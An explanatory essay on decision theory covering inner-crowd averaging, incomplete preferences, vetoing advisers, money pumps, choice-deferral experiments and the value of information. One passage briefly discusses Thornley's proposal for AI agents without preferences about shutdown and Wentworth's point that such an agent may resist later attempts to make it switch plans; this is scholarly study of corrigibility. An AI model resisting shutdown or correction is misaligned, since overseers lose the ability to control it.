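Chandrasekher and colleagues prove that the game fits exactly those preferences that meet all of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms except the one that imposes caution. They also show that, under one natural condition, the person learns by applying Bayes' rule to every credence in every set. But as with Fudenberg and Levine's two selves, the same preferences also fit a single agent, one who chooses how cautious to be.

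### Does it help to average one's own guesses?

If people have several internal opinions, averaging them should give a more accurate answer. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested this in 2008 with eight questions about percentages, such as the share of the world's airports that are in the United States. 255 people had to make a second, different guess straight away, and another 173 had to do so three weeks later. The average of the two guesses had a squared error 8% lower than that of the first guess in the immediate group and 18% lower in the delayed group.

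Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Measuring the crowd within again* (2014), with 471 students who guessed again at once and 140 who waited. The average of the two guesses was again more accurate than either guess alone. Averaging improved on the first guess by 8% without the delay and 10% with it, too small a difference to show that waiting helped.

Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tried to get a more useful second opinion from the same person. They asked 101 students in Basel to date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. Later, 51 of them simply guessed again. The other 50 had to assume that their first answer was wrong, think of reasons why, and guess again. Herzog and Hertwig also worked out how much these 50 would have gained in accuracy by averaging their first guess with another student's.

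| First guess averaged with | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) | Guesses on opposite sides of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| A simple second guess | 0.3 | 7.9% |
| A second guess after considering why the first was wrong | 4.1 | 13.6% |
| Another student's guess | 7.1 | 17.6% |

On these figures, a deliberate second opinion from oneself improves accuracy a little over half as much as someone else's does. However, 12 of the 50 students became less accurate. White and Antonakis (2013), in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement*, also found that the advantage of the special instructions depends on how accuracy is measured. Students who simply guessed again often repeated their first answer, perhaps because they knew they couldn't improve on it. With measures unaffected by such repeats, the difference between the two groups disappeared. This result and Van de Calseyde and Efendić's finding that an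 imagined friend helps mainly on hard questions make the benefit of arguing with oneself look fairly fragile.

The largest test took place in Dutch casinos. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, analysed three annual contests in which visitors guessed how many small objects were in a large plastic champagne glass. The closest guess won or shared €100,000. There were almost 1.2 million guesses, and about 60,000 people a year made more than one. They used geometric averages because a few enormous guesses distorted the ordinary averages. In 2013 the glass held 12,564 objects. The ordinary average of the guesses was 74,936, and the geometric average was 10,168. This doesn't support pooling credences geometrically, because a credence can't exceed 1.

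Averaging a person's own guesses helped only a little. Among people who made at least ten guesses, the average of one person's ten guesses was less accurate than the average of one guess each from two people. Even the average of an unlimited number of guesses from one person would only roughly match the two-person average.

The reason is that each person has a personal bias, a tendency to guess too high or too low, and their guesses also vary randomly. Van Dolder and van den Assem estimated that personal bias varied about twice as much as the random part. Suppose the expected squared error of a guess is 3, with 2 from bias and 1 from random variation. Averaging infinitely many guesses from one person removes only the random part, leaving 2. Averaging one guess from each of two people halves both parts, leaving 1.5.

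Waiting between guesses helped more here than in the replication by Steegen and colleagues. Averaging two guesses reduced the squared error by 16–18% when people submitted them together, and by about 30% when they submitted them more than five weeks apart. The players chose their own timing, so those who waited may have differed in other ways. Averaging five guesses made in quick succession worked at least about as well as averaging two made more than six days apart, so guessing more often was better than waiting when time was short.

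## Is it rational to postpone a choice when the advisers cannot agree?

Suppose an agent gives each adviser a veto instead of averaging their views. The Optimist wants to approve the project and the Pessimist doesn't, so the agent has no preference between approving and declining, and it stays with the status quo. If the project needs the agent's approval to start, the Pessimist vetoes it. But if the project goes ahead unless the agent cancels it, the Optimist vetoes the cancellation and the project proceeds, even though the payoffs and credences are the same in both cases.

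A small subsidy for approval would decide the choice for an indifferent agent, but not for this one. If approval earns an extra 20 whether or not the project is sound, the Optimist values approval at 95 and the Pessimist values it at −5, so the Pessimist still objects. The Pessimist would agree only if the subsidy were more than 25.

### From vetoes to gaps and back

Vetoes therefore produce incomplete preferences. Wentworth's result about committees is the converse. He starts with an agent that has gaps in its preferences and constructs advisers who would produce those gaps. We can picture his pizzas on a graph with one adviser's utility on each axis. Plain cheese is at (0, 0), pepperoni at (1, 0), mushroom at (0, 1), and the pizza with both toppings at (1, 1). The agent prefers one pizza to another if the first is higher on at least one axis and lower on neither. It does not rank pepperoni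 against mushroom because each is higher on a different axis.

The order dimension of an agent's preferences is the smallest number of axes that can reproduce them. It is 1 for an agent that ranks everything and 2 in the pizza example. With finitely many options, the order dimension is always finite, because only finitely many complete rankings agree with the preferences the agent does have, and a committee with one adviser for each of these rankings reproduces those preferences. If the agent leaves A and B unranked, some of the rankings put A higher and others put B higher, so the committee would veto a swap in either direction.

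The smallest committee that would produce an agent's preferences may be very different from the real one. For example, if each of May's three criteria had a veto, two advisers with exactly opposite rankings of the marriage partners could replace them without changing the agent's preferences.

Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok extended the result to lotteries in 2004. They kept the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, with a slightly stronger version of continuity, but dropped completeness. Their model gives the agent a set of utility functions U instead of a single one. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, use this model and state it as follows. The agent finds lottery p at least as good as lottery q exactly when

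Σ p(z)u(z) ≥ Σ q(z)u(z) for every u in U,

where z runs over the possible outcomes. Each function u is in effect an adviser who maximises expected utility and has a veto. If U contains only one function, the agent is an ordinary expected utility maximiser. Adding an adviser whose utilities are an average of the others' changes nothing, because she never objects to a swap that all the others accept.

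Individual advisers may also be undecided. Kurata and Nakamura study this problem for groups of people. If some members prefer policy A to policy B and the rest can't compare the two, the members don't share a preference that the group could adopt. But none of them thinks B is at least as good as A, and Kurata and Nakamura propose that the group shouldn't think so either. Applied to advisers, this principle means that if all of them are undecided between two options, the agent must be undecided too. Without the principle, the agent could reach a decision by ignoring some of the advisers' utility functions.

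### Staying with the status quo

Bewley (2002) applied the same idea to credences in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, first circulated in 1986. His agent has a set of credences and prefers one option to another if the first has a higher expected utility on all of them. He also assumed that the agent leaves the status quo only for an option it prefers, an assumption he called inertia. If the agent's credences range from 0.5 to 0.9, it declines the project, because it approves only if its lowest credence is above 0.6.

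Maximin expected utility also leads the agent to decline, but the two rules differ once a project is under way. Suppose the agent has already approved the project and can still cancel without penalty. An agent using maximin compares the worst cases, −25 for continuing and 0 for cancelling, and cancels. Bewley's agent continues, because cancelling is worse at a credence of 0.9. For the same reason, Bewley's agent would pay less than 50 for a ticket that pays 100 if the project is sound, but would sell the ticket only for more than 90.

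Bewley wanted to explain why people who disagree so rarely bet with each other. If each gave an event a single probability, any difference would leave room for a bet that both found attractive. His agents instead give an event a range of probabilities, and two of them bet on it only if one's lowest probability is above the other's highest.

He claimed only that inertia is consistent with rationality, not required by it. On his view, a rational person pursues her goals as well as she can. If her goals don't settle whether an alternative is better than the status quo, she makes no mistake by choosing either.

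Inertia can still leave someone worse off if she doesn't look ahead. In one of Bewley's examples, a person will later earn either 3 or 5, and puts the chance of the lower income between 1/6 and 1/3. She borrows 2 to spend now, ignoring a small chance that someone will offer her insurance. When the offer comes, she turns it down because buying insurance would lower her expected utility if the chance of a low income were 1/6. Yet planning to borrow slightly more, and to buy a little insurance if offered it, would have given her a higher expected utility at every probability in her range.

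### Choosing without settling the conflict

The philosopher Isaac Levi gave the status quo no special role. In *Hard Choices* (1986), he argued that people must often choose before they have balanced their conflicting values, and that a rational choice need only be admissible, not optimal. An option is admissible if it has the highest expected utility under at least one pair of credences and utilities that the agent considers permissible. In the project example, approving and declining are both admissible, so the agent may use another criterion, such as the best worst case, to choose between them.

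On this account, waiting is one more option, and it is rational only if it is the best one by some permissible standard. It might be best if a test next week could change an adviser's recommendation, but a deadlock is not in itself a reason to postpone.

A more permissive rule, called maximality, allows any option unless some alternative is better on every permissible credence. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2003) contrast it with Levi's rule and maximin in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. All three rules reduce to maximising expected utility if the agent has only one credence. Levi's rule and maximality also permit the same options when there are only two, but they can differ when there are three. Suppose the agent could run a pilot scheme instead of approving or declining the whole project. The table shows the expected utility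 of two possible pilots, only one of which is available.

| Option | Pessimist (credence 0.5) | Compromise (credence 0.6) | Optimist (credence 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | −25 | 0 | 75 |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor pilot: +20 if sound, −40 if unsound | −10 | −4 | 14 |
| Good pilot: +50 if sound, −60 if unsound | −5 | 6 | 39 |

The Pessimist prefers either pilot to approving, and the Optimist prefers either pilot to declining. Neither approving nor declining is better than a pilot at every credence, so maximality permits whichever pilot is available. Levi also counts the credences between the advisers' as permissible. He admits the good pilot because it is the best option at a credence of 0.6, but rules out the poor pilot because it is not the best option at any credence.

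Levi argues in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* that comparing options two at a time is not always enough to evaluate a choice. The pilots illustrate this, because each compares with approving and declining in the same way, yet only one of them is ever best. If the agent can use a lottery, it has a good reason to reject the poor pilot, because a 30% chance of approving is better for both advisers, worth 22.5 to the Optimist and −7.5 to the Pessimist. If it can't, the case against the poor pilot is weaker, since the poor pilot is a compromise that neither adviser ranks last.

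### The money pump

Levi's rule and maximality both let an agent choose freely between approving and declining. Critics object that this exposes the agent to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves it worse off than when it started. Suppose the agent can cancel an approval for a fee of 5.

1. The agent starts by declining, which is worth 0 to both advisers.
2. It gets a chance to approve after all. Approval is worth 75 to the Optimist and −25 to the Pessimist, so the agent has no preference and may accept.
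3. It then gets a chance to cancel, which would leave both advisers with −5. The Optimist would rather continue and the Pessimist would rather cancel, so the agent again has no preference and may cancel.

The agent has paid 5 to return to where it began, and both advisers agree that this is worse than approving neither trade. But its preferences permitted the two trades and did not require them. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, calls this a non-forcing money pump, unlike one in which the agent's preferences compel it to accept a sure loss.

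Inertia prevents the loss because the Pessimist vetoes the approval. More generally, if each new position must be better than the last for every adviser, no series of surprise offers can leave the agent worse off.

An agent without inertia can protect itself by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up. Having given up 0, it refuses −5 and continues with the project. It can also plan ahead, because before the first trade it can see that approving and then cancelling is worse for both advisers than declining from the start. But planning is not enough if the agent reconsiders after approving. By then it can no longer decline for free, and it has no preference between continuing and paying to cancel. It must either stick to its plan or take into account what it has given up.

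The philosopher Johan Gustafsson objects that a rational agent's preferences between its options should not depend on the past. This is a serious objection to an agent that follows an old plan against its present preferences. It has less force here because the agent's preferences stay the same. The agent uses the past only to choose between options it can't rank.

### A contract between vetoing advisers

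Vetoes can also make an agent miss gains, as Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue in *Why Not Subagents?*. They imagine sharing a pizza, which they swap for another only if both prefer the new one. They are arguing against Wentworth's earlier view that there is nothing wrong with incomplete preferences. Nate Soares had persuaded Wentworth that this view was mistaken.

| Utility for | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
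|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Wentworth | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David Lorell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Wentworth and Lorell both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But Wentworth vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Their joint preferences therefore leave anchovy unranked against both mushroom and pepperoni. We can't treat these gaps as ties, because mushroom and pepperoni would then have the same utility as anchovy, and so as each other, even though both people prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

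Before any offers arrive, Wentworth and Lorell sign a contract in which each gives up the veto just described. Their joint ranking is now complete: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

Suppose that half the time Lorell and Wentworth have a mushroom pizza and someone offers them anchovy, and the other half they have an anchovy pizza and someone offers them pepperoni. Without the contract, they refuse every offer, and their average utilities are 2 for Lorell and 1.5 for Wentworth. With the contract, the averages rise to 2.5 and 2, because they have anchovy as often as before but get pepperoni instead of mushroom the rest of the time.

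This contract would be a bad deal for Lorell if they started with anchovy 80% of the time, because his average would fall from 2.6 to 2.2. They can solve this with a random draw at signing that gives Lorell a 25% chance of losing his veto, while Wentworth gives up his for certain. They would then expect to have anchovy as often as before, but Lorell's average would rise to 2.8 and Wentworth's from 1.2 to 1.4. If Lorell keeps his veto, anchovy and pepperoni remain unranked, but they can now count as a tie.

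Wentworth and Lorell argue that some contract of this kind is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't compare a third with either. They conclude that such an agent has a reason to become a utility maximiser. They present the argument as intuitive rather than fully rigorous, and it relies on several assumptions.

One assumption is that the advisers have the same beliefs about future offers. If one adviser expects mostly offers of pepperoni and the other expects mostly offers of anchovy, there may be no probabilities for the contract that both find attractive. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance between the advisers might solve this problem.

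Wentworth and Lorell also assume that the advisers think about the future when they sign the contract but not when they trade. An adviser with foresight might accept anchovy without a contract if he expected to exchange it for sausage later. They acknowledge the inconsistency, but point out that it makes sense if a designer or evolution shapes the preferences in advance. Alternatively, the advisers could value each pizza partly for what they might later exchange it for. These values would change as time ran out or news arrived, so the contract would have to specify a policy rather than a fixed ranking.

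The contract must also be binding. Once Lorell has his anchovy pizza, he would like his veto back.

If a committee expects many offers and can make binding agreements, the argument gives it a good reason to trade vetoes. The argument doesn't help with a single decision between approving and declining the project, because any chance of approval makes the Pessimist worse off.

### Can an agent keep its gaps?

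Petersen denies that incomplete preferences cause the loss. The pizza committee considers one offer at a time and keeps what it has whenever its members disagree. An agent that compared whole plans could see that, when the two kinds of offer are equally likely, accepting both is better for Lorell and Wentworth than refusing both. It would accept them without ranking anchovy against the other pizzas.

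Petersen's choice rule builds on one from Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Bradley argues that rational preferences need not be complete or even transitive, as long as no cycle contains a strict preference. His agent eliminates every option worse than another, and then any option exactly as good as an eliminated one. Petersen applies this rule to plans and adds that, among the plans acceptable now, the agent avoids any that was worse than another when both were available.

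Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never chooses a plan worse than another it could have chosen, provided it knows which choices may lie ahead. The result also covers uncertain events, but if the probability of an event depends on what the agent plans to do afterwards, the agent has to work backwards from its last choice. The proofs for uncertain events assume a single credence in each event, so they don't cover an agent split between the Optimist's credence and the Pessimist's.

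Even if the agent avoids losses, it might end up acting as though its preferences were complete. Petersen describes a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule is walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will eat. But it could just as well have chosen the water, so its behaviour doesn't reveal a preference for hay.

Wentworth replied that for some purposes, such as Elliott Thornley's proposal to build AI agents that lack preferences about when they are shut down, what matters is how the agent behaves after it chooses a plan. Wentworth argued that after choosing, the agent acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen and Wentworth are partly answering different questions, since an agent can be free to choose either of two plans at first and still resist any later attempt to make it switch.

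Options that the agent didn't foresee can restrict its later choices. Suppose someone can rank two beach hotels and can rank two mountain huts, but can't compare a hotel with a hut. She turns down the better hotel for a hut, then unexpectedly has a chance to switch to the worse hotel. Under Petersen's rule, she must stay in the hut because she has already turned down the better hotel. She therefore acts as if she preferred the hut to the worse hotel, although she can't compare them.

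Petersen proves that this effect has limits if the options fall into groups like these, where the agent can compare any two options within a group but none across groups. The best option in each group always remains open, so the agent never has to act as if it preferred the better hotel to the better hut or the reverse. The proof covers unforeseen choices but not unforeseen chance events. It shows that an agent can keep some of the gaps in its preferences without accepting a sure loss, but not that the agent will want to keep them when a contract is available.

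### The price of leaving options open

Someone who can't decide may prefer to choose a menu, a set of options from which she will pick later. For example, she might reserve two holidays instead of choosing one now. Pejsachowicz and Toussaert (2017), in *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility*, study a rule they call Cautious Deferral: "Whenever in doubt, don't commit; just leave options open."

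In this model, a person has two preference relations over menus. An incomplete one contains the comparisons she is sure about, and a complete one describes what she actually chooses. The theorem concerns when the second could result from applying Cautious Deferral to the first. It assumes independence and continuity, as models of menu choice commonly do, and shows that if she is undecided about even one comparison, she must value flexibility everywhere, so she can never strictly prefer a menu to a larger one that contains it.

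Independence helps explain how a single doubt can affect so many of her choices. It requires that mixing a third menu into two others not reverse her preference between them, so her choices where she is in doubt constrain her choices between menus she can easily compare.

Leaving one's options open whenever in doubt conflicts with the wish to restrict oneself, as Schelling's smokers do when they carry no cigarettes. A smoker might sensibly prefer a holiday cottage without cigarettes to the same cottage with a packet in the drawer. If she also leaves her options open whenever she is in doubt, and is undecided about anything at all, her preferences must violate independence or continuity.

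## Why do people postpone choices in experiments?

Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2022), in *Attitudes toward choice with incomplete preferences*, found that the same person's attitude to having a choice could vary between menus, depending on her preferences over the options. In Pejsachowicz and Toussaert's model, by contrast, a single doubt makes a person value flexibility everywhere.

Most experiments test the simpler idea that people postpone choices because they are torn. Schelling once seemed to do this when he found two attractive encyclopedias in a bookshop and bought neither, although he would happily have bought one if it had been the only one there.

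In *Choice under Conflict*, Tversky and Shafir (1992) looked for the same pattern in several studies. In the best-known study, people imagined passing a shop with a one-day sale on CD players. They could buy a player or wait until they knew more about the models.

| Players in the shop | Share who would wait |
|---|---|
| A popular Sony at $99, well below its usual price | 34% |
| The same Sony, and a top-of-the-line Aiwa at $169, also well below its usual price | 46% |
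| The same Sony, and an inferior Aiwa at its usual price of $105 | 24% |

Someone who prefers the Sony to waiting has no reason to wait when a second player is added, because she can still buy the Sony. If people maximise utility, adding a player should therefore never raise the share who wait. Adding the good Aiwa raised that share by 12 percentage points, while adding the poor one lowered it by 10. Tversky and Shafir's explanation is that people offered two good players have to weigh price against quality, while the poor Aiwa only makes the Sony look better.

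They found a similar effect with real rewards. Students who had earned $1.50 could exchange it for a metal pen, and 25% kept the money. When a pair of plastic pens was also offered as an alternative, 53% kept the money.

People who saw the good Aiwa may have inferred from two bargains in one shop that there were more elsewhere, as Kalai's diner learned about the kitchen from the frog's legs. But thirty years later, *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* went back to the published data and added 40 direct and conceptual replications, with 26,703 participants in total. The results raised a more basic doubt about whether the original effects replicate, and the paper concluded that a robust link between conflict and postponing had yet to be shown.

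This also weakens related findings. Dhar and Nowlis, in *The effect of time pressure on consumer choice deferral*, reported that time pressure made people postpone less when conflict was high but not when it was low. We would expect this if conflict caused people to postpone, but the finding relies on the kind of comparison that the replications call into question.

### Three reasons to postpone

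A group average can't show why any particular person postponed. Gerasimou (2018), in *Indecisiveness, undesirability and overload revealed through rational choice deferral*, worked out how three kinds of postponer would behave across many menus:

- Indecision: she takes an option only if she finds it at least as good as every other option on the menu. If there is no such option, she postpones.
- Unattractive options: she can rank everything, but she takes the best option only if it is above a fixed standard.
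- Overload: she can rank everything, but she postpones if the menu is too complex, for instance because it has too many options.

| Reason for postponing | Faced with a single option | If the menu she postponed on gets smaller | If a clearly better option joins that menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indecision | Always takes it | She may now choose | She takes the new option |
| Unattractive options | Refuses it if it is below her standard | She still postpones | She takes the new option if it meets her standard |
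| Overload | Always takes it | She may now choose | She still postpones |

Suppose the student with the two flats would take either one on its own, but postpones when both are available. Both flats meet her standards, so her standards can't be the reason. Now a third flat comes up that is cheaper, quieter and more central than the other two. She takes it if she was undecided between the first two, but postpones again if two flats were already too many for her.

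Gerasimou notes that in research on choice overload, people choosing from a large menu often stop postponing when researchers add a clearly dominant option. Indecision can explain this but his overload model can't, which hints that indecision is the more common reason for postponing.

All three kinds of postponer are consistent when they do choose. If one of them ever picks A over B, that person never picks B when A is available. The undecided person is therefore safe from the money pump, which relies on an agent that accepts options it can't rank.

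The indecision model can be read as a committee of internal advisers that acts only when some option is best for every adviser. This is stricter than Bewley's inertia, because Gerasimou's undecided person may postpone even if every adviser prefers each option to having none of them. Gerasimou suggests that this can still make psychological sense, and cites Mary Frances Luce's work on people who postpone to avoid later regret and self-blame.

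### Forced and unforced choices

*Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments at the University of St Andrews with five headsets that cost about the same but were hard to compare; one, for example, was wireless but from a little-known brand. Each participant saw all 26 menus of two to five headsets. A forced group of 128 people had to pick a headset from every menu, while an unforced group of 154 could also answer "I'm not choosing now".

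At the end, each person made a final choice from one randomly selected menu, and one in four won the headset they chose. Winners who had postponed on that menu lost £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second. Winners who changed an earlier choice lost £4 or £6. People who could rank the headsets therefore had no reason to postpone, while those who expected to change their minds could postpone to avoid the larger loss.

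In the unforced group, 35% of people postponed at least once, and they did so on nearly half of the menus. When people did choose, 71% of the unforced group were perfectly consistent, compared with 57% of the forced group. The difference was statistically significant only when the researchers combined the two experiments. In a further experiment with lotteries instead of headsets, they found no significant overall difference.

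Postponing also makes consistency easier, because someone who chooses from few menus has few chances to contradict herself. To correct for this, Costa-Gomes and colleagues simulated people who chose at random from the same menus. About 10% of the simulated people in the unforced group were consistent by chance, and almost none in the forced group. Subtracting these shares leaves 61% and 57%, which removes most of the gap between the groups.

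A personality questionnaire gave better evidence that forcing indecisive people to choose makes them less consistent. In the forced group, 70% of the most decisive third were consistent, compared with 47% of the least decisive third. This comparison needs no correction, since everyone in the group chose from all 26 menus. In the unforced group, the least decisive third did as well as the most decisive third, with 78% and 72% consistent.

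But being forced to choose may also help people discover what they want. In the forced group, the odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each new menu, while the unforced group showed no clear improvement. Excluding everyone's first five decisions narrowed the gap between the groups from 14 points to 8.

Most people who postponed choices departed from utility maximisation by hesitating, and seldom contradicted themselves. The average person in the unforced group would have to change 4.8 of her 26 decisions to be a perfect utility maximiser if every postponement counts as an error, but only 0.65 if we consider just her active choices.

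The indecision model fitted 81% of the postponers better than utility maximisation did. This was easy to do, because the version of utility maximisation in the comparison predicts no postponing at all. The indecision model's perfect fit for 30% of the postponers is more impressive. For example, one participant chose headset V over two others and headset Z over the same two, but postponed whenever both V and Z were available.

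The results give little support to overload as an explanation, because people postponed about as often on large menus as on small ones. They also didn't seem to postpone to gain information. Participants in the first experiment, who could try the headsets before their final choice, postponed about as often as those in the second, who could not. However, postponing cost twice as much in the first experiment, which may have hidden a difference.

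The experiments provide less evidence on whether people postpone because the options are unattractive. The first experiment included menus with a single headset, and 58 people in the unforced group postponed on at least one of these. Costa-Gomes and colleagues excluded these people from the main analysis because postponing made no sense when a winner would get the same headset anyway and lose £1. The main results hold with them included. But some of them may have disliked a headset, so the remaining sample can't show how common indecision is compared with dislike.

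### Liking both or being unable to compare

The headset experiments allowed only one choice per menu, so someone who liked two headsets equally had to pick one and appeared to prefer it. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2026), Gerasimou reports an experiment that let people choose several options at once. The 273 participants saw 50 menus of two to four options. Each option was a pair of £10 gift cards, such as one for a supermarket and one for a bookshop. Half the participants could also postpone choosing, which cost them 30p if the computer later drew that menu for their reward.

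A person who is indifferent between two options should choose both or neither whenever both are on the menu. Under the indecision model, a person who can't compare them should never choose either while the other is available. Gerasimou also tested a model in which a person with incomplete preferences never postpones and chooses every option that no other option beats.

The table shows which model came closest to each person's decisions. A model counted as fitting only if it was within five decisions of a perfect match, with a partly correct choice counting as a fraction of an error. Even the closest of the randomly simulated participants were about 14 decisions from a perfect match.

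| Best-fitting model | Forced to choose (138 people) | Free to postpone (135 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Utility maximisation, with ties allowed | 44% | 22% |
| Incomplete preferences: choose whatever nothing else beats | 12% | 5% |
| Incomplete preferences: postpone unless one option is at least as good as all others | 0% | 27% |
| None of these | 44% | 45% |

Across both groups, utility maximisation best fitted 33% of people, and the two models with incomplete preferences best fitted 22%. Of the 37 people whom the indecision model fitted best, 30 were also indifferent between some options. These people behaved visibly differently when they liked two options equally than when they could not compare them, as the theory of incomplete preferences predicts.

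The experiment also supports the idea that unforced choices are more consistent. Ignoring postponements, Gerasimou found that 13% of participants who could postpone were perfectly consistent, compared with 4% of those who couldn't. Luck can't explain the gap here, because almost no simulated participants were perfectly consistent.

The labels in the table are not very stable, however. When Gerasimou analysed the first and second halves of each person's decisions separately, the same model fitted best in both halves and overall for only 15 of the 74 classified people who could postpone. Another 17 moved from incomplete preferences to utility maximisation, perhaps because they worked out what they wanted as they chose, while 8 moved in the opposite direction.

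People postponed on 12% of menus with two options, 7% with three and 4% with four, the opposite of what choice overload predicts. Indecision can produce this pattern. Suppose someone prefers one of the six gift-card pairs to all the others but can't compare the other five with each other. She postpones whenever her favourite is missing, which happens on two thirds of the menus with two options, half of those with three and a third of those with four.

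Someone who found only one pair attractive enough would postpone on the same menus. A menu with a single option would distinguish the two explanations, but this experiment had none. Dislike is still a less natural explanation, because everyone eventually had to take a pair home, even if they postponed.

### Postponing because the decision matters

People may also postpone a decision simply because it is important. *Decision importance as a cue for deferral* (Krijnen, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans, 2015) reports seven online experiments on this with US participants. In the first, 200 people imagined a letter from their employer about a popular retirement plan. They could join it, or look at other plans and decide later. 87% postponed the decision when it would affect 80% of their retirement income, compared with 69% when it would affect 3%.

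Searching longer makes sense when more money is at stake, so the later experiments removed such reasons to wait. In the second, 302 participants could switch plans or quit at any time, so joining at once didn't reduce their flexibility, and waiting meant saving less. They still postponed more often when the stakes were high (79%) than when they were low (65%).

In the third experiment, 305 people chose between two discounted laptops that might be gone if they looked elsewhere. When they couldn't return the laptop, 33% postponed the choice, compared with 21% when they had six months to exchange it. This result is weaker evidence that importance itself makes people postpone, since people have a good reason to look further before making a purchase they can't undo.

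The fourth experiment is the strictest test. It concerned a decision with either a large or a small effect on the participant's career. Postponing could not produce new information, and for half the participants it cost $20. Krijnen and colleagues found that people still postponed the important decision more. They conclude that people treat importance as a cue to take more time, whether or not the time is useful.

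If so, campaigns that stress the importance of saving for retirement could lead some people to put it off. When Krijnen and colleagues asked 100 people about a company that ran such a campaign, 75 expected more employees to join the plan and none expected fewer. But all the decisions in these experiments were imaginary, so the $20 may not have deterred anyone.

### Can we infer conflict from hesitation?

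Tversky and Shafir created a conflict and looked at whether people postponed choosing. The headset and gift-card experiments instead observed who postponed and inferred a conflict. This inference is sound only to the extent that other causes of postponing can be ruled out.

The stakes were much the same on every menu in those experiments, so importance can't explain why someone chose easily from one pair of headsets and postponed on the next. An inability to compare certain headsets can explain this pattern. Some people may still have postponed more than others because they took the whole experiment more seriously.

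The questionnaire provides a partial check, because it measured indecisiveness separately from the choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, postponers scored 0.44 on average and the rest of the unforced group 0.36. But when Costa-Gomes and colleagues compared people best described by the indecision model with those best described by utility maximisation, the scores were 0.42 and 0.37, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

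There is thus reasonable evidence that a minority of people postpone because they can't compare particular options, but much less evidence that adding a rival option makes people in general postpone. Two of Krijnen and colleagues' experiments also varied how much the options conflicted, and people postponed important decisions more, however much the options conflicted. This effect disappeared only in the last experiment, where one option was clearly better than the rest. An important decision can therefore make people hesitate even without much conflict, but apparently not when the right choice is obvious.

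## When is more information worth waiting for?

In Krijnen and colleagues' experiments, people put off important decisions even when they could learn nothing by waiting. Waiting makes more sense if they would learn something that might change their choice. The value of information is the expected utility of learning something and then choosing, minus the expected utility of choosing now.

### What a test of the project is worth

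At a credence of 0.7 that the project is sound, approving is worth 25. If the agent could first find out for certain, it would have a 70% chance of learning that the project was sound and gaining 100, and a 30% chance of learning that it was unsound and declining, for a gain of 0. That averages 70, so perfect information is worth 70 − 25 = 45, which is the most any test of the project can be worth.

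Real tests make mistakes. Suppose one gives the right result 80% of the time, whether the project is sound or not.

| Project and test result | Probability | Payoff from following the test | Payoff from approving now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, favourable | 0.56 | 100 | 100 |
| Sound, unfavourable | 0.14 | 0 | 100 |
| Unsound, favourable | 0.06 | −150 | −150 |
| Unsound, unfavourable | 0.24 | 0 | −150 |
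| Average | | 47 | 25 |

The test raises the agent's expected payoff from 25 to 47, so it is worth 22. With the test, the agent misses a sound project 14% of the time, which lowers the expected payoff by 14, but avoids an unsound one 24% of the time, which raises it by 36.

If the test costs more than 22, whether through a fee or a loss from delay, the agent should approve at once. For example, waiting would be a mistake if a sound project would pay less than about 61 by the time the result came in, or if the proposal had more than a 47% chance of lapsing in the meantime.

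A less accurate test might be worth nothing. If it were right only 60% of the time, an unfavourable result would lower the agent's credence to about 0.61, which is still above the break-even credence of 0.6, so the agent would approve whatever the result.

### Why free information cannot hurt

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that meets certain conditions. Suppose the agent can learn which of several results, E₁ to Eₙ, is true.

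1. Let A be the option the agent would choose without the information.
2. After any result, the agent picks the option that is best given that result. It could still pick A, so its choice is at least as good as A given that result.
3. Weight each of these comparisons by the probability of the result and add them up. The total for A is simply A's expected utility now. Learning first is therefore at least as good as choosing A now.

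In symbols,

Σₖ P(Eₖ) × max EU(option | Eₖ) ≥ max Σₖ P(Eₖ) × EU(option | Eₖ),

where each maximum is over the options. The left side is the average of the maximums and the right side is the maximum average, as Bradley and Steele (2016) put it in *Can free evidence be bad?* The left side is strictly larger if some possible result would make A worse than another option.

Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why we should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less if both are equally correct relative to their own evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces an earlier version of Good's argument to a 1931 article by Hosiasson, a Polish logician. Frank Ramsey had also proved a similar result in a note he never published, and Leonard Savage proved one in 1954.

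The theorem concerns expected utility, so true information can still lead to a worse outcome. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, imagines someone who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying in is worth 8 to her, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out averages 7, so she would stay in. If she learns that it isn't raining, going out averages 10 and she goes. If it is in fact windy, she gets 6 instead of 8. Before she checks, though, she can expect 9.3 from checking, because she is as likely to gain 6 from sun as to lose 2 from wind.

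The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Learning is free. It leaves the options, the value of their outcomes and the facts themselves unchanged.
- Exactly one of the possible results is true, and the agent learns which.
- The agent will revise its credences by Bayes' rule, and knows this in advance.
- The agent maximises expected utility both before and after learning, with the same utilities.

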